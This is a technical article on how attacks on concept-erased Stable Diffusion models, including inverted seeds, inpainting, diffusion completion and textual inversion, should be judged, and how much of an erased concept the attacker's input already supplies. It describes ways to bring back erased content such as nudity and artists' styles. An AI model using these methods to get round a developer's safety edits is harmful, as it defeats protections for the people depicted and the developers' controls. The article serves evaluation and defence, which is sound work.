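# Did the Erased Image Generator Remember, or Did the Attacker Supply the Picture? Judging Image and Latent Attacks on Concept Erasure

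## What would it mean for an erased image generator to still know a concept?

Concept erasure methods edit a trained image generator so that it stops producing chosen content, such as an artist's style, a class of object, a person's likeness, or nudity. The developer changes the model's weights, the numbers set in training, and tries to leave its other abilities intact. If the edit works, a company can publish the weights without publishing the unwanted ability. Researchers test these edits by attacking them, and some attacks give the edited model a picture of what it should no longer draw, either directly or in encoded form.

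In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) attacked versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open text-to-image model, from which other groups had erased "church". For each of a set of church pictures, they computed a seed (the starting noise from which a diffusion model generates an image) that the erased model would turn back into the picture. They then ran the erased model from that seed, with the picture's caption as the prompt. For a model erased with a method called ESD, they report that a classifier detected a church in 96% of the outputs. The outputs also closely matched the originals, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.76 decibels. This measure compares images pixel by pixel, and the group treats 25 decibels and above as high quality. They concluded that erased models "do not forget" the erased concepts.

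That conclusion may be right, but the seed came from a picture of a church. Either the erased model supplied the church, or it redrew one that the seed already specified. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because of what the model does with a seed and which part of the process erasure changes.

### From seed to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means it works mostly on a compressed version of the image. An encoder turns an image into a small array of numbers called the latent. In version 1.4, which Rusanovsky and colleagues used, the latent has 4 × 64 × 64 entries, or 16,384 numbers. A decoder turns a latent back into a full image. The denoising network sits between the encoder and the decoder and does the generating.

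Training teaches the network to recognise noise. The training procedure takes the latent z₀ of a real image and mixes it with random noise ε:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As the step number t rises, α_t falls, so the mixture z_t contains less of the image and more noise. The network receives z_t, t and the image's caption c, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared error of that prediction. The network can tell the noise from the image only if its weights encode a good deal about what images look like. If the training images include churches, some of that information will be about churches.

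To generate an image, the sampler draws a latent of pure random noise (the seed), uses the network to predict the noise in it, removes some of that noise, and repeats the process, commonly for 50 steps. The decoder then turns the result into an image. Some samplers add fresh randomness along the way, but others, such as DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), add none, so a given seed and prompt always yield the same image. With such a sampler, inversion can estimate the seed behind a given picture by running the steps approximately in reverse.

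The prompt enters through guidance. At every step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and another with null text, i.e. an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them by a factor s greater than 1:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big)$$

In ordinary use, the seed is random and carries no information about the subject, so the word "church" and the weights must together make the output a church. In the inversion experiment, the seed is no longer independent of the subject.

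### What ESD changes

ESD stands for Erased Stable Diffusion. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced it as a method that needs only the name of the concept and no images. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights θ*, and trains a second copy, with weights θ, towards this target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\big)$$

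Here x_t is a partly denoised image. The difference in the large parentheses is what the word "church" adds to the original model's prediction, and the target subtracts this difference, scaled by η. After 1,000 training steps, the word pushes the image away from churches instead of towards them. One variant, ESD-x, retrains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the network. The other, ESD-u, retrains the remaining layers. Gandikota and colleagues prefer ESD-u for objects and nudity, where they want the erasure to hold even if the prompt never names the concept. Both variants leave the encoder and decoder unchanged.

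The target specifies what the network should predict for the prompt "church", but not for an empty prompt or for a seed that someone has computed from a church picture. Changes to shared weights can affect these cases too, and ESD-u relies on that, but the training objective does not require it. Gandikota and colleagues nevertheless claimed in 2023 that the method removes concepts permanently and that even a user with access to the weights cannot get around it.

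To check the edit, they generated 500 images per class with the prompt "an image of a" followed by the class name, and ran a standard image classifier on them. Across ten object classes, the average share of images in which the classifier's top guess was the named class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. Attack success rate is a similar measure, the share of attacked outputs in which a classifier detects the erased concept. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), plain prompts produced the concept in 3.6% of images from ESD-x models and 1.0% from ESD-u models, averaged over ten objects and three art styles. Textual inversion, an attack that uses example images to optimise an artificial word until the erased model draws the concept, raised these rates to 65.9% and 31.8%.

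These rates depend on the classifier as well as the model. In the test by Gandikota and colleagues, the classifier found a cassette player in only 15.6% of the images the unedited model drew of cassette players, so a low rate for that class is weak evidence of erasure. Rates from different papers also aren't directly comparable. Plain prompts succeeded against ESD-u 12.6% of the time in one paper and 1.0% in the other, but the papers used different lists of concepts. The more serious limitation here is that the rate measures how often churches appear in the output, not where they came from.

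### Stored, reachable, or produced unaided

If the erased concept is churches, "the concept is still there" can mean three things. It can be a claim about storage, that the weights hold information about churches learned from training examples. It can be a claim about reach, that some input makes the model output a church. Or it can be a claim about unaided production, that the model outputs a church when nothing in the input depicts one. Papers on erasure switch between these meanings quite freely, and an experiment that establishes one claim may not settle the others.

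Storage has the clearest definition and is the hardest to test. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) sets a strict standard for language models, which is a model trained from the start without the data in question. Methods that only make an output less likely, or train the model to refuse, do not meet it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, accept retraining as the usual "gold standard" but point out how badly it fits a concept. One can delete a particular picture of Spiderman from a training set, but it is much less clear what deleting "Spiderman" requires, since photographs also show people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Churches pose the same problem, since they stand in the background of many village views and wedding pictures. Gandikota and colleagues disclaim this standard. They write that ESD does not try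 to simulate the absence of known training items, because nobody knows which items taught the model the concept.

Output tests are a poor way to tell whether a network still stores a concept. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a layer's activity into separate features, to examine 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers. The procedure finds the features belonging to the forgotten class and steers them while the classifier runs. For most of the methods, the forgotten class returned at a high rate, so the information had survived in the network even though its outputs no longer showed it. This result may not hold for image generators, but it shows what direct evidence about storage would look like.

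Rusanovsky and colleagues define remembering to mean that "the model can generate an image or a concept". They explicitly include images the model arrives at by generalising, so it can remember a picture that was not in its training data. Forgetting means that the model can no longer produce the image, or any image of the concept, "with a reasonable likelihood", a qualification that excludes seeds the sampler would practically never draw. This definition has its uses, since a person who wants certain pictures never to appear may not care how they arise. But the same paper also states that "the erased concept information persists in the model", which most readers will take as a claim about storage. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make that claim openly in *TINA*, an inversion attack that uses no prompt, and call a successful reconstruction "definitive proof that the visual knowledge persists".

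However, what a model has stored can differ from what a prompt can make it produce. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons images and therefore on no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. Asked for Mickey Mouse, it draws something very like him, apparently because people had taken and shared photographs at Disney World. By the letter of the retraining standard, this model has nothing to unlearn, even though a two-word prompt produces the character.

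Gandikota and colleagues made a larger but less controlled comparison. On 4,703 test prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts. Version 2.0, which its developers trained from scratch on data filtered to remove explicit images, produced 417. Version 1.4 with nudity erased by ESD produced 134. The model that should have learned least about the concept produced it about three times as often as the one trained on unfiltered data and then edited. The filter surely missed some images, so the figures do not isolate the effect of generalisation, but they show that one cannot infer what a model has stored about a concept from how often it produces it.

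Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways an edit can erase a concept. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit steers generation away from the concept and may leave the underlying knowledge intact. In destruction-based removal, it suppresses or eliminates that knowledge. They set a strict criterion for true destruction, that "the model should no longer generate the concept under any circumstances" and should keep no residual knowledge of it. In the abstract of the published version, they describe destruction a little more mildly, as lowering the probability of the concept when no prompt asks for it, "potentially removing it entirely". After testing seven methods, they judge that most existing techniques steer generation away from a concept without destroying the model's knowledge of it.

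The criterion treats any output of the concept as evidence that the model still stores it. This inference holds only if no input can supply what the weights lack, and in known cases an input does. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one person's data. A user enters public facts about that person, the model combines them with patterns learned from similar people, and the output reveals the person's state of health. Shumailov and colleagues, in *UnUnlearning* (2024), describe the general form of this in language models, in which the prompt reintroduces forgotten knowledge and the model then behaves as if it had never lost it. They argue that even perfect unlearning is therefore not enough to control content. A seed computed from a church picture looks like the visual counterpart, although one has to measure how much of the picture it carries over.

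Some probes avoid the difficulty because they supply no picture. Lu and colleagues also ran the erased models on the original prompt while adding extra random noise after each denoising step. The classifier then found the concept in 30.7% of images from ESD-x and 27.7% from ESD-u. Those rates are somewhat inflated, because the group ran the probe several times and kept the image that best matched the concept's name. But neither the prompt nor the noise depicts anything, so the concept in those images must have come from the models' weights. This is evidence that the erased models can produce the concept unaided, and therefore that they still store it.

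### The church case again

The ESD model counts as remembering the church under Rusanovsky and colleagues' definition, provided that the seed is likely enough. It also has not truly lost the concept under Lu and colleagues' criterion, because it draws a church in at least one circumstance. Neither standard requires checking what the seed contained.

The experiment does not settle whether the erased model still stores the concept of a church. Rusanovsky and colleagues also ran the procedure on the original model, before any erasure, and got nearly the same results. The classifier again detected a church in 96% of outputs, and the agreement with the source pictures was 28.71 decibels, against 28.76 for the erased model. This could mean that ESD left the model's knowledge of churches untouched, or equally that the procedure never drew on that knowledge, in which case removing it would have changed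 nothing.

By 2023, there was already evidence that an erased model could still produce churches unaided. In the plain-prompt test by Gandikota and colleagues, erasing "church" lowered the detection rate only from 73.8% to 54.2%. The edit had mostly removed the crosses and left the buildings. If the copy that Rusanovsky and colleagues tested behaves similarly, a prompt with the word "church" is enough to show that it still has the concept.

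The tench, a freshwater fish, is a better test of what inversion can add, because ESD lowered its plain-prompt rate from 78.4% to 9.6%. With seeds computed from pictures of tench, the classifier detected the fish in 78% of outputs from both the erased model and the original. The evidence for surviving knowledge depends much more on the seeds here, and it is only as strong as the assumption that they did not already contain the fish.

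## How much of the concept does the attacker's input already contain?

An input can name a concept or depict it. A generator that has never learned what a tench looks like can't draw one from the word "tench" alone, so if that prompt produces a good tench, the fish's appearance came from the weights. A photograph of a tench already shows the body shape, fins and olive colour, and a model may be able to reproduce those features whether or not it has learned them. Attacks on erased models use both kinds of input and several in between.

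Naming a concept takes far less information than depicting it. Ten bits are enough to pick one class out of 1,000. A Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompt can hold at most 75 word pieces from a vocabulary of about 49,000, which is roughly 1,170 bits, or 146 bytes. The table lists inputs roughly in order of how much they can depict, from least to most.

| Input to Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Size | What it can fix about the output |
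|---|---|---|
| Prompt | up to 75 word pieces | the concept's name, or a description in words |
| Learned word embedding | 768 numbers per artificial word | a general appearance, but no particular layout |
| Picture with a hole | 634,557 colour values, if the hole covers 19% of a 512 × 512 picture | everything outside the hole |
| Noised or half-denoised picture | 16,384 numbers, partly noise | from the rough layout to almost everything, depending on the noise |
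| Inverted seed | 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers | a whole picture |

The order is only approximate, since a picture with most of its area hidden can carry less than a lightly noised one. Size is also no more than a ceiling. A random seed has 16,384 numbers too and carries nothing about churches. (What a learned embedding reveals about the erased model depends on what a capable model can do with a concept it was never trained on.)

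Searching through outputs also adds a little information. In their added-noise probe, Lu and colleagues kept the best of 24 images for each prompt. That choice supplies at most log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits, which is far too little to describe a church.

For larger inputs, an evaluator has to measure how much of the input's capacity the concept takes up. The simplest measurement is the input-only baseline, which is the concept score of the attacker's input before the erased model adds anything. If a classifier will judge the output, the evaluator first runs the same classifier on the input.

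### Filling a hole in a picture

In inpainting, a model fills a blank region of a picture to fit its surroundings. Lu and colleagues used inpainting as another test of the seven erasure methods they studied. They generated pictures with the original model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, covered the centre of each 512 × 512 picture with a white box of 225 × 225 pixels, and had the erased models fill it. They reasoned that a model with no knowledge of the concept should not be able to fill the box correctly.

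They scored the results with a classifier and with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They had CLIP compare only the filled region with the concept's name, "to prevent artificially inflated similarity scores", but had the classifier judge the full image, including the part the model had not touched.

| Model | Classifier, plain prompt (%) | Classifier, full image after inpainting (%) | CLIP score inside the hole |
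|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 77.7 | 29.5 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 69.1 | 26.9 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 69.1 | 26.8 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 68.2 | 26.3 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 66.8 | 25.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 61.7 | 24.8 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 68.5 | 23.9 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 63.8 | 22.7 |

UCE and RECE rewrite the cross-attention weights with a direct formula instead of ordinary training. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on pictures of the concept to make them less probable. The Task Vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains against them.

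By the classifier's count, every erased model appears to fail. The gradient-ascent model produces the concept from only 0.6% of plain prompts, yet the classifier detects it in 61.7% of the inpainted pictures. But Lu and colleagues, who also looked at the pictures, write that STEREO and gradient ascent produce "little to no meaningful inpainting". If they are right, the classifier is mostly responding to the 81% of each picture that was left visible. For example, a box over the middle of a church can leave the spire, the ends of the roof and the graveyard in view.

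The problem is worse for styles, because brushwork and palette run across the whole canvas. Lu and colleagues point out that the Task Vector model still fills in recognisable images of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, even though it resists textual inversion. But a model can continue the surrounding texture into a hole without having learned that the texture is Van Gogh's.

The missing baseline is the classifier's score on the same pictures with the hole filled in grey. The interpretation depends heavily on this score. The original model's untouched pictures score about 78%. If the grey-filled pictures scored 60%, the filled region could add at most 18 percentage points, and UCE's model, at 69.1%, would have added about nine. If they scored 68%, UCE's model would have added about one. If they scored above the gradient-ascent model's 61.7%, that model's fillings would have made the concept harder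 to recognise.

Grey is a better fill than the original box's white because a bright square can itself change the classifier's output. A grey square still has visible edges, so it would be sensible to try a blurred fill too and report both scores.

The CLIP scores separate the models better. Lu and colleagues also report them for plain prompts, and because the erased models almost never draw the concept from those, the scores give a rough baseline. The gradient-ascent model scores 24.3 on plain prompts and 24.8 inside the hole, so what it fills in matches the concept barely better than what it draws from a plain prompt. ESD-x's score rises from 21.1 to 26.8, and UCE's from 22.4 to 26.9.

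This suggests that the last two models drew something relevant to the concept, but we can't tell from the scores how much of it came from their weights. The standard deviations range from about two points to just over five, and a crop from the middle of a picture is not strictly comparable with a whole picture. The surroundings also influence what the model draws in the hole, so a model that merely extends a stone wall inwards will raise the match with "church".

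### What noise leaves of a picture

Hiding part of a picture removes some regions completely. Adding noise degrades all of it at once, by an amount that the noising formula fixes exactly. The picture has weight √ᾱ_t and the noise has weight √(1−ᾱ_t), where ᾱ_t is the usual symbol in later papers for the α_t in the account of training. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, define the signal-to-noise ratio as

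$$\mathrm{SNR}(t) = \frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the picture with the power of the noise, and it limits how much information can get through. If the noise is random and independent of the picture, each number in the latent can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + SNR) bits, by Shannon's result for a noisy channel. Stable Diffusion scales its latents to a variance of roughly one, so the result applies fairly directly.

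| ᾱ | Weight of picture | Weight of noise | SNR | Ceiling for 16,384 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.949 | 0.316 | 9 | 27,200 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 | 8,192 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.949 | 0.11 | 1,245 bits |
| 0.0047 (last step) | 0.068 | 0.998 | 0.0047 | 55 bits |

On the schedule that Lin and colleagues give for Stable Diffusion, ᾱ reaches 0.9 at about step 100 of 1,000, 0.5 at about step 355 and 0.1 at about step 675. At ᾱ = 0.1, a noised picture can carry about as many bits as the longest possible prompt. The picture's bits encode shapes and colours, whereas the prompt's bits encode words, which are useful only to a model that has learned what they refer to.

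Large shapes survive noise best. Averaging over a patch of 8 × 8 entries divides the noise power by 64 but leaves a uniform area unchanged. At ᾱ = 0.1, this raises the signal-to-noise ratio for a uniform patch from 0.11 to about 7. As noise is added to a picture of a church, the window tracery is therefore lost long before the dark shape of the building against a pale sky.

Even at the noisiest training step, some of the original image remains. Lin and colleagues found that this leftover signal includes the average level of each channel and that Stable Diffusion learns to rely on it. In ordinary use the seed averages about zero, so the model produces images of medium brightness even when the prompt asks for solid black. *Exploiting the Signal-Leak Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023) adds that many other latent diffusion models use the same noise schedule. These models have learned to act on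 very faint traces of a picture in their starting noise, and an attacker's seed can contain such traces.

### Finishing what the original model began

A partly denoised latent looks like a noised picture, but its noise is not independent of the picture, so the ceiling above does not apply. Lu and colleagues tested such latents using a method they call diffusion completion. The original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model ran the rest. If the steps are evenly spaced on Stable Diffusion's schedule, ᾱ is below 0.02 after five steps and only about 0.04 after ten.

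The classifier then detected the concept in the following percentages of images. The first column repeats the plain-prompt results, where the original model contributed no steps.

| Erased model | 0 steps by the original | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 62.1 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 37.8 | 54.8 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 36.9 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 21.2 |
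| Task Vector | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

It helps to read each row as a dose-response curve, where the dose is the number of steps drawn by the original model, which certainly has the concept. At 50 steps the original model draws the whole picture, so the rate has to be 78.0%, the original's own score, even if the erased model is useless. A high rate at a large dose is therefore little evidence that the erased model remembers the concept, and how early the curve rises is more informative.

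STEREO's rate rises from 3.2% to 21.2% when the dose doubles. Lu and colleagues present this as a surprising weakness in a method that resists adversarial prompts well. It may be one, but the model also received twice as much help. ESD-u, by contrast, jumps to 32.5% with the first five steps and gains only 4.4 points from the next five, with a standard deviation of about three points on each figure. For ESD-u, five steps by the original model seem to be enough, and additional steps matter less.

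The bottom rows of the table are a partial control. The gradient-ascent model received latents made the same way and turned 3.2% of them into images of the concept at the larger dose. Ten steps by the original model therefore don't by themselves make every model produce the concept, so the 62.1% for UCE must depend partly on UCE's weights. This makes the completion test better evidence of surviving knowledge than the inpainting test, where all the models scored alike.

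However, the comparison is confounded. Gradient ascent trained its model specifically to make such pictures improbable, and it also damaged other abilities. The classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 52.2% of that model's images, compared with 75.0% for UCE. A model that had never learned about churches might complete more of the partly generated churches than the gradient-ascent model does.

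An input-only baseline is also possible here, because the network's noise prediction at any step implies an estimate of the finished picture, which a classifier can score. Lu and colleagues show such estimates beside the outputs but report no scores for them. The scores would probably be low, because early estimates are blurry and classifiers are trained on sharp photographs. A low score would not prove that the input lacked the concept, since a generator may be able to use a blurry image that a classifier cannot recognise.

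### How a seed can encode a whole picture

A seed can contain a picture of a church, even though it is an array of numbers that usually looks like static. The arithmetic of DDIM sampling, introduced in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020), makes this possible.

The sampler starts each step with a noisy latent z_t and the network's prediction ε_θ(z_t, t) of the noise in it. Solving the noising formula for the clean latent gives an estimate:

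$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The sampler then adds the same predicted noise back to this estimate, in the smaller amount that belongs to the next step:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$$

No fresh randomness enters. A change of scale makes the step easier to follow. Let y_t = z_t/√ᾱ_t be the latent rescaled so that the picture always has weight one, and let s_t = √((1−ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t) be the amount of noise on that scale. The two equations then combine into

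$$y_{t-1} = y_t - (s_t - s_{t-1})\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$$

Each denoising step subtracts a multiple of the predicted noise, and inversion adds it back. The difficulty is that the prediction depends on z_t, which is exactly what inversion is trying to find. DDIM inversion uses the latent it already has and assumes that ε_θ(z_{t−1}, t) is close enough. Starting from the encoded picture z_0 and adding up all the steps gives the seed:

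$$z_T = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,\Big(z_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}(s_t - s_{t-1})\,\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t)\Big)$$

The source picture z_0 appears directly in this formula. Its weight in Stable Diffusion is about 0.07, so this direct contribution is too faint to notice, but the picture also determines every prediction in the sum. Generation from the seed subtracts the same terms in the opposite order. If the network makes the same predictions during generation, the terms cancel and the output is the source picture.

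The cancellation works even when the network's predictions are bad. If the network always predicted zero, the seed would be a faint copy of the picture, and sampling would scale it back up perfectly. A perfect reconstruction therefore shows that the steps are reversible, but by itself it isn't evidence of what the network has learned.

The seed also has the same number of entries as the latent, so no bottleneck forces it to drop detail. The encoder does compress the picture beforehand, from 786,432 colour values to 16,384 numbers, and the decoder fills in fine detail afterwards. Neither step uses the denoising network that ESD edits.

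In practice, the predictions differ slightly between the two directions, and smaller steps reduce the difference. Song and colleagues encoded and reconstructed test pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0023 (about 26 decibels) with 50 and 0.0001 (about 40 decibels) with 1,000. The network had not trained on these pictures, but it had trained on others from the same classes.

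### Finding the picture in the seed

Traces of the source are often visible in the seed without any denoising. *There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) measured how strongly neighbouring entries correlate. In SDXL, a larger successor of Stable Diffusion, the index was 0.036 for random noise, 0.155 for inverted seeds and 0.637 for the generated pictures in latent form. Inverted seeds were also smoother where the picture was plain, such as in areas of sky, and the researchers could make out the rough shapes of objects. They conclude that inverted seeds "contain information about the source generation".

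Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, generated pictures from known seeds so they could compare each recovered seed with the true one. For face pictures, the AIDI method rebuilt the image with a mean squared error of about 0.00002, but its recovered seeds were 0.88 away from the true ones. An array of zeros would be about 1 away. Some recovered seeds showed an outline around the person's head, and the group saw the same pattern with churches and bedrooms. Evidently, quite different seeds can produce almost the same picture, and inversion tends to find a seed that still resembles the picture.

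Looking at the seed is nevertheless a poor way to check whether it contains the concept. Staniszewski and colleagues trace most of the visible structure to the first steps of inversion. When they replaced those steps with ordinary random noising, the correlations largely went away and the reconstructions remained as good. A seed can therefore look like static and still encode its source. (Whether the sampler would ever draw such a seed by chance is a separate question.)

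Running a classifier on the seed would therefore give a misleadingly low baseline. The classifier's score on the picture from which the attacker computed the seed is a fairer one. That score may overstate how much of the concept the seed contains, since inversion loses some detail, but it is the right upper limit for an attack that aims to reproduce that picture.

### Inverted seeds in M-ErasureBench

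Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *M-ErasureBench*, that makes this comparison possible. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 150 pictures for each of ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, and computed seeds from them by DDIM inversion. They used the erased model for the inversion in the white-box condition and the original model in the black-box condition. The erased model then generated an image from the seed in 50 steps, with one of four prompts, and they used an object detector to check whether the class appeared.

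With plain prompts and random seeds, the detector found the class in 26.5% of images for ESD, 18.5% for UCE and 15.0% for Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts. The percentages with inverted seeds follow.

| Prompt | ESD, white-box | ESD, black-box | UCE, white-box | UCE, black-box | Receler, white-box | Receler, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null text | 92.9 | 57.3 | 94.9 | 95.2 | 94.4 | 79.0 |
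| "image" | 70.7 | 40.7 | 74.7 | 58.9 | 77.3 | 44.8 |
| "object" | 55.7 | 53.1 | 47.9 | 36.9 | 56.9 | 54.4 |
| Class name | 57.5 | 39.5 | 91.2 | 34.7 | 59.7 | 28.0 |

Weng and colleagues read the results as showing that erasure methods disrupt the link between words and images without fully erasing the concept. They included the test because "the inverted latent inherently preserves concept-related information". But if the latent already preserves the concept, the concept's reappearance in the output is weak evidence that the model retained it.

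The detector found the class in 96.1% of the source pictures, which serve as the input-only baseline, and no combination of method and prompt exceeds that rate. With null text and white-box seeds, each erased model's rate for each of the ten classes is also within eight points of the source pictures' rate for that class. These results are consistent with the models reproducing the input. The models could still be recovering the erased concept, but a baseline of 96% leaves almost no room to detect it.

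The effect of the prompts supports the same reading. With null text, guidance has nothing to amplify, so the sampler can closely retrace the inverted path. Adding any word pushes it off that path. For the UCE model with white-box seeds, the harmless word "object" lowers the rate from 94.9% to 47.9%, while the name of the erased class lowers it only to 91.2%. The rate probably reflects how far each prompt pushes the sampler away from the stored picture, since "object" would be unlikely to remove knowledge that the class name left intact.

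It also matters which model does the inversion. In a white-box test, the erased model reverses its own steps, which it can do well even if its predictions differ from the original model's. In the black-box test, its predictions of what to subtract have to match the original's. UCE edits only cross-attention, so with an empty prompt it probably makes nearly the same predictions as the original, and its rate hardly changes. ESD's rate falls from 92.9% to 57.3%, which suggests that its edit changes these predictions more.

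One result doesn't fit this account well. When Weng and colleagues computed the seeds with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the null-text rate for ESD was 89.9%, much higher than with version 1.4, from which the ESD model was made. They suggest that seeds from a different model fall outside the regions where the erased model learned to suppress the concept, but this explanation is untested. They also describe the rates as consistently higher than in the ordinary black-box test, but UCE's fell from 95.2% to 78.1%.

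Their proposed defence, IRECE, also helps show what the input contributes. About ten steps into sampling, it uses attention maps to find the part of the latent linked to the concept and replaces that part with random noise. With null text and white-box seeds, this lowered the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE.

So most of the effect depended on a particular region of the supplied latent. But an unedited model with an empty prompt might also fail to produce the object, so the drop does not show that the erased models lack the concept. The images in which the object still appeared are more interesting, because either the noise missed part of the object or the model reconstructed it from the surroundings.

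### Restricting the input

An evaluator can also restrict the inputs in advance, for example by capping the input-only baseline. A cap works better on each input than on the average. With a 10% cap on the average, a set of 100 inputs can still include ten fully recognisable pictures, and those ten may account for every success. It is safer to discard each input in which the classifier already detects the concept and compute the success rate on the rest.

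This rule still admits inputs in which the classifier misses the concept. A picture for which "church" is the classifier's second guess still contains much of the concept, so the rule should exclude any input with the concept among the top five guesses, which Lu and colleagues already record. For a class that the classifier recognises badly, such as cassette players, the ceiling would admit nearly everything. Seeds should be judged by the pictures they were computed from, so a seed computed from a photograph of a tench would fail, but one computed from a photograph of an angler with empty hands could pass.

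Masks can hide the defining part of the concept instead of a fixed square in the middle. For a church, that might mean the tower, the crosses and the arched windows. Attention maps like those in IRECE could help place the mask, but with the same trade-off that Weng and colleagues describe for their defence. A low threshold also removes neighbouring objects, and a high one leaves traces behind. The masked input still contains the surrounding context and the shape of the hole. A mask cut exactly around a fish outlines the fish, so the hole needs a simple shape and a generous margin. The approach does not work for styles, which have no single part to hide.

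An outline of a tench shows its shape and pose, while a close crop of its side shows its colour and scales. Either may be enough for a model that can still draw fish in general to produce something close to a tench, so the test is whether the output also gets the missing features right. Automatic edge detection can reveal too much for this test, because the edges of a church include its crosses and windows.

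With noised pictures, the evaluator can set the limit as a value of ᾱ and calculate the maximum number of bits the input can carry about the original picture. This calculation is valid only if the evaluator draws fresh noise, because an attacker who chooses the noise, as in inversion, can encode the picture in it. Even with fresh noise, the broad layout and main colours survive at values of ᾱ where fine detail is lost.

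Reporting results at several doses shows how much the outcome depends on the help given, though it does not keep the concept out of the input. Lu and colleagues' completion test has two doses, and the plain prompt supplies a third. Testing at one, two and three steps would show where each curve begins to rise, and testing at 20 or 30 would show where the original model's drawing starts to determine the result. Each dose needs its own input-only baseline, and conclusions about the erased model's knowledge should rest mainly on doses where that baseline is still low.

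Very strict limits on the attacker's input, however, make the test close to a plain prompt with a random seed, which is the case that erasure methods train for. A model could pass that test and still store the concept, so an evaluator needs inputs that contain enough information to get around the edit but not enough to supply the concept themselves.

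## Does a likely seed show that the model remembers the picture?

A seed that encodes a church will usually produce a church, so reconstruction alone proves little about an erased model. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore also consider whether the seed is likely. They hypothesize that a properly erased model should have no likely seed that can reproduce a picture of the concept at high quality.

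The condition makes sense because the sampler draws each number in a seed independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. If every seed that led to a church had entries in the hundreds, ordinary use would never draw one, and a developer could reasonably say that the model had forgotten churches. That defence fails if church seeds look like ordinary draws.

The test is also fair to erasure methods, because a method can pass by moving church seeds into a region the sampler never draws from while leaving the seeds of other pictures where they are. Rusanovsky and colleagues looked for this in nine erasure methods and six concepts, though not in every combination, and found no case of it.

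### Relative distance

For each model, the group inverted two sets of captioned pictures. The erased set E shows the concept, and the reference set R consists of pictures without it from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They then computed each seed's negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower for likelier seeds. They found the raw values hard to interpret, so they compared both sets with the values for truly random seeds, written N:

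$$d_N(E,R) = \frac{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(E),\,\mathrm{NLL}(N)\big)}{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(R),\,\mathrm{NLL}(N)\big)}$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far the values in one histogram must shift to turn it into another. A relative distance of 1 means that seeds for the erased concept are as far from random seeds as seeds for ordinary photographs are. A successful edit should give a much larger number, and the group's made-up example of success scores 43.

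The real models did not come close to that. For each concept, the table gives the range across the erased models, taken from the paper's supplement.

| Concept | PSNR, erased models (dB) | Relative distance, erased models | Relative distance, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.1–34.3 | 0.54–1.45 | 1.37 |
| Van Gogh | 27.2–27.6 | 1.18–1.77 | 1.76 |
| Church | 28.7–28.8 | 1.78–2.17 | 2.06 |
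| Garbage truck | 28.9–29.0 | 1.05–1.94 | 1.98 |
| Parachute | 32.3–32.5 | 1.77–2.43 | 2.17 |
| Tench | 31.4 | 0.42–1.03 | 0.52 |

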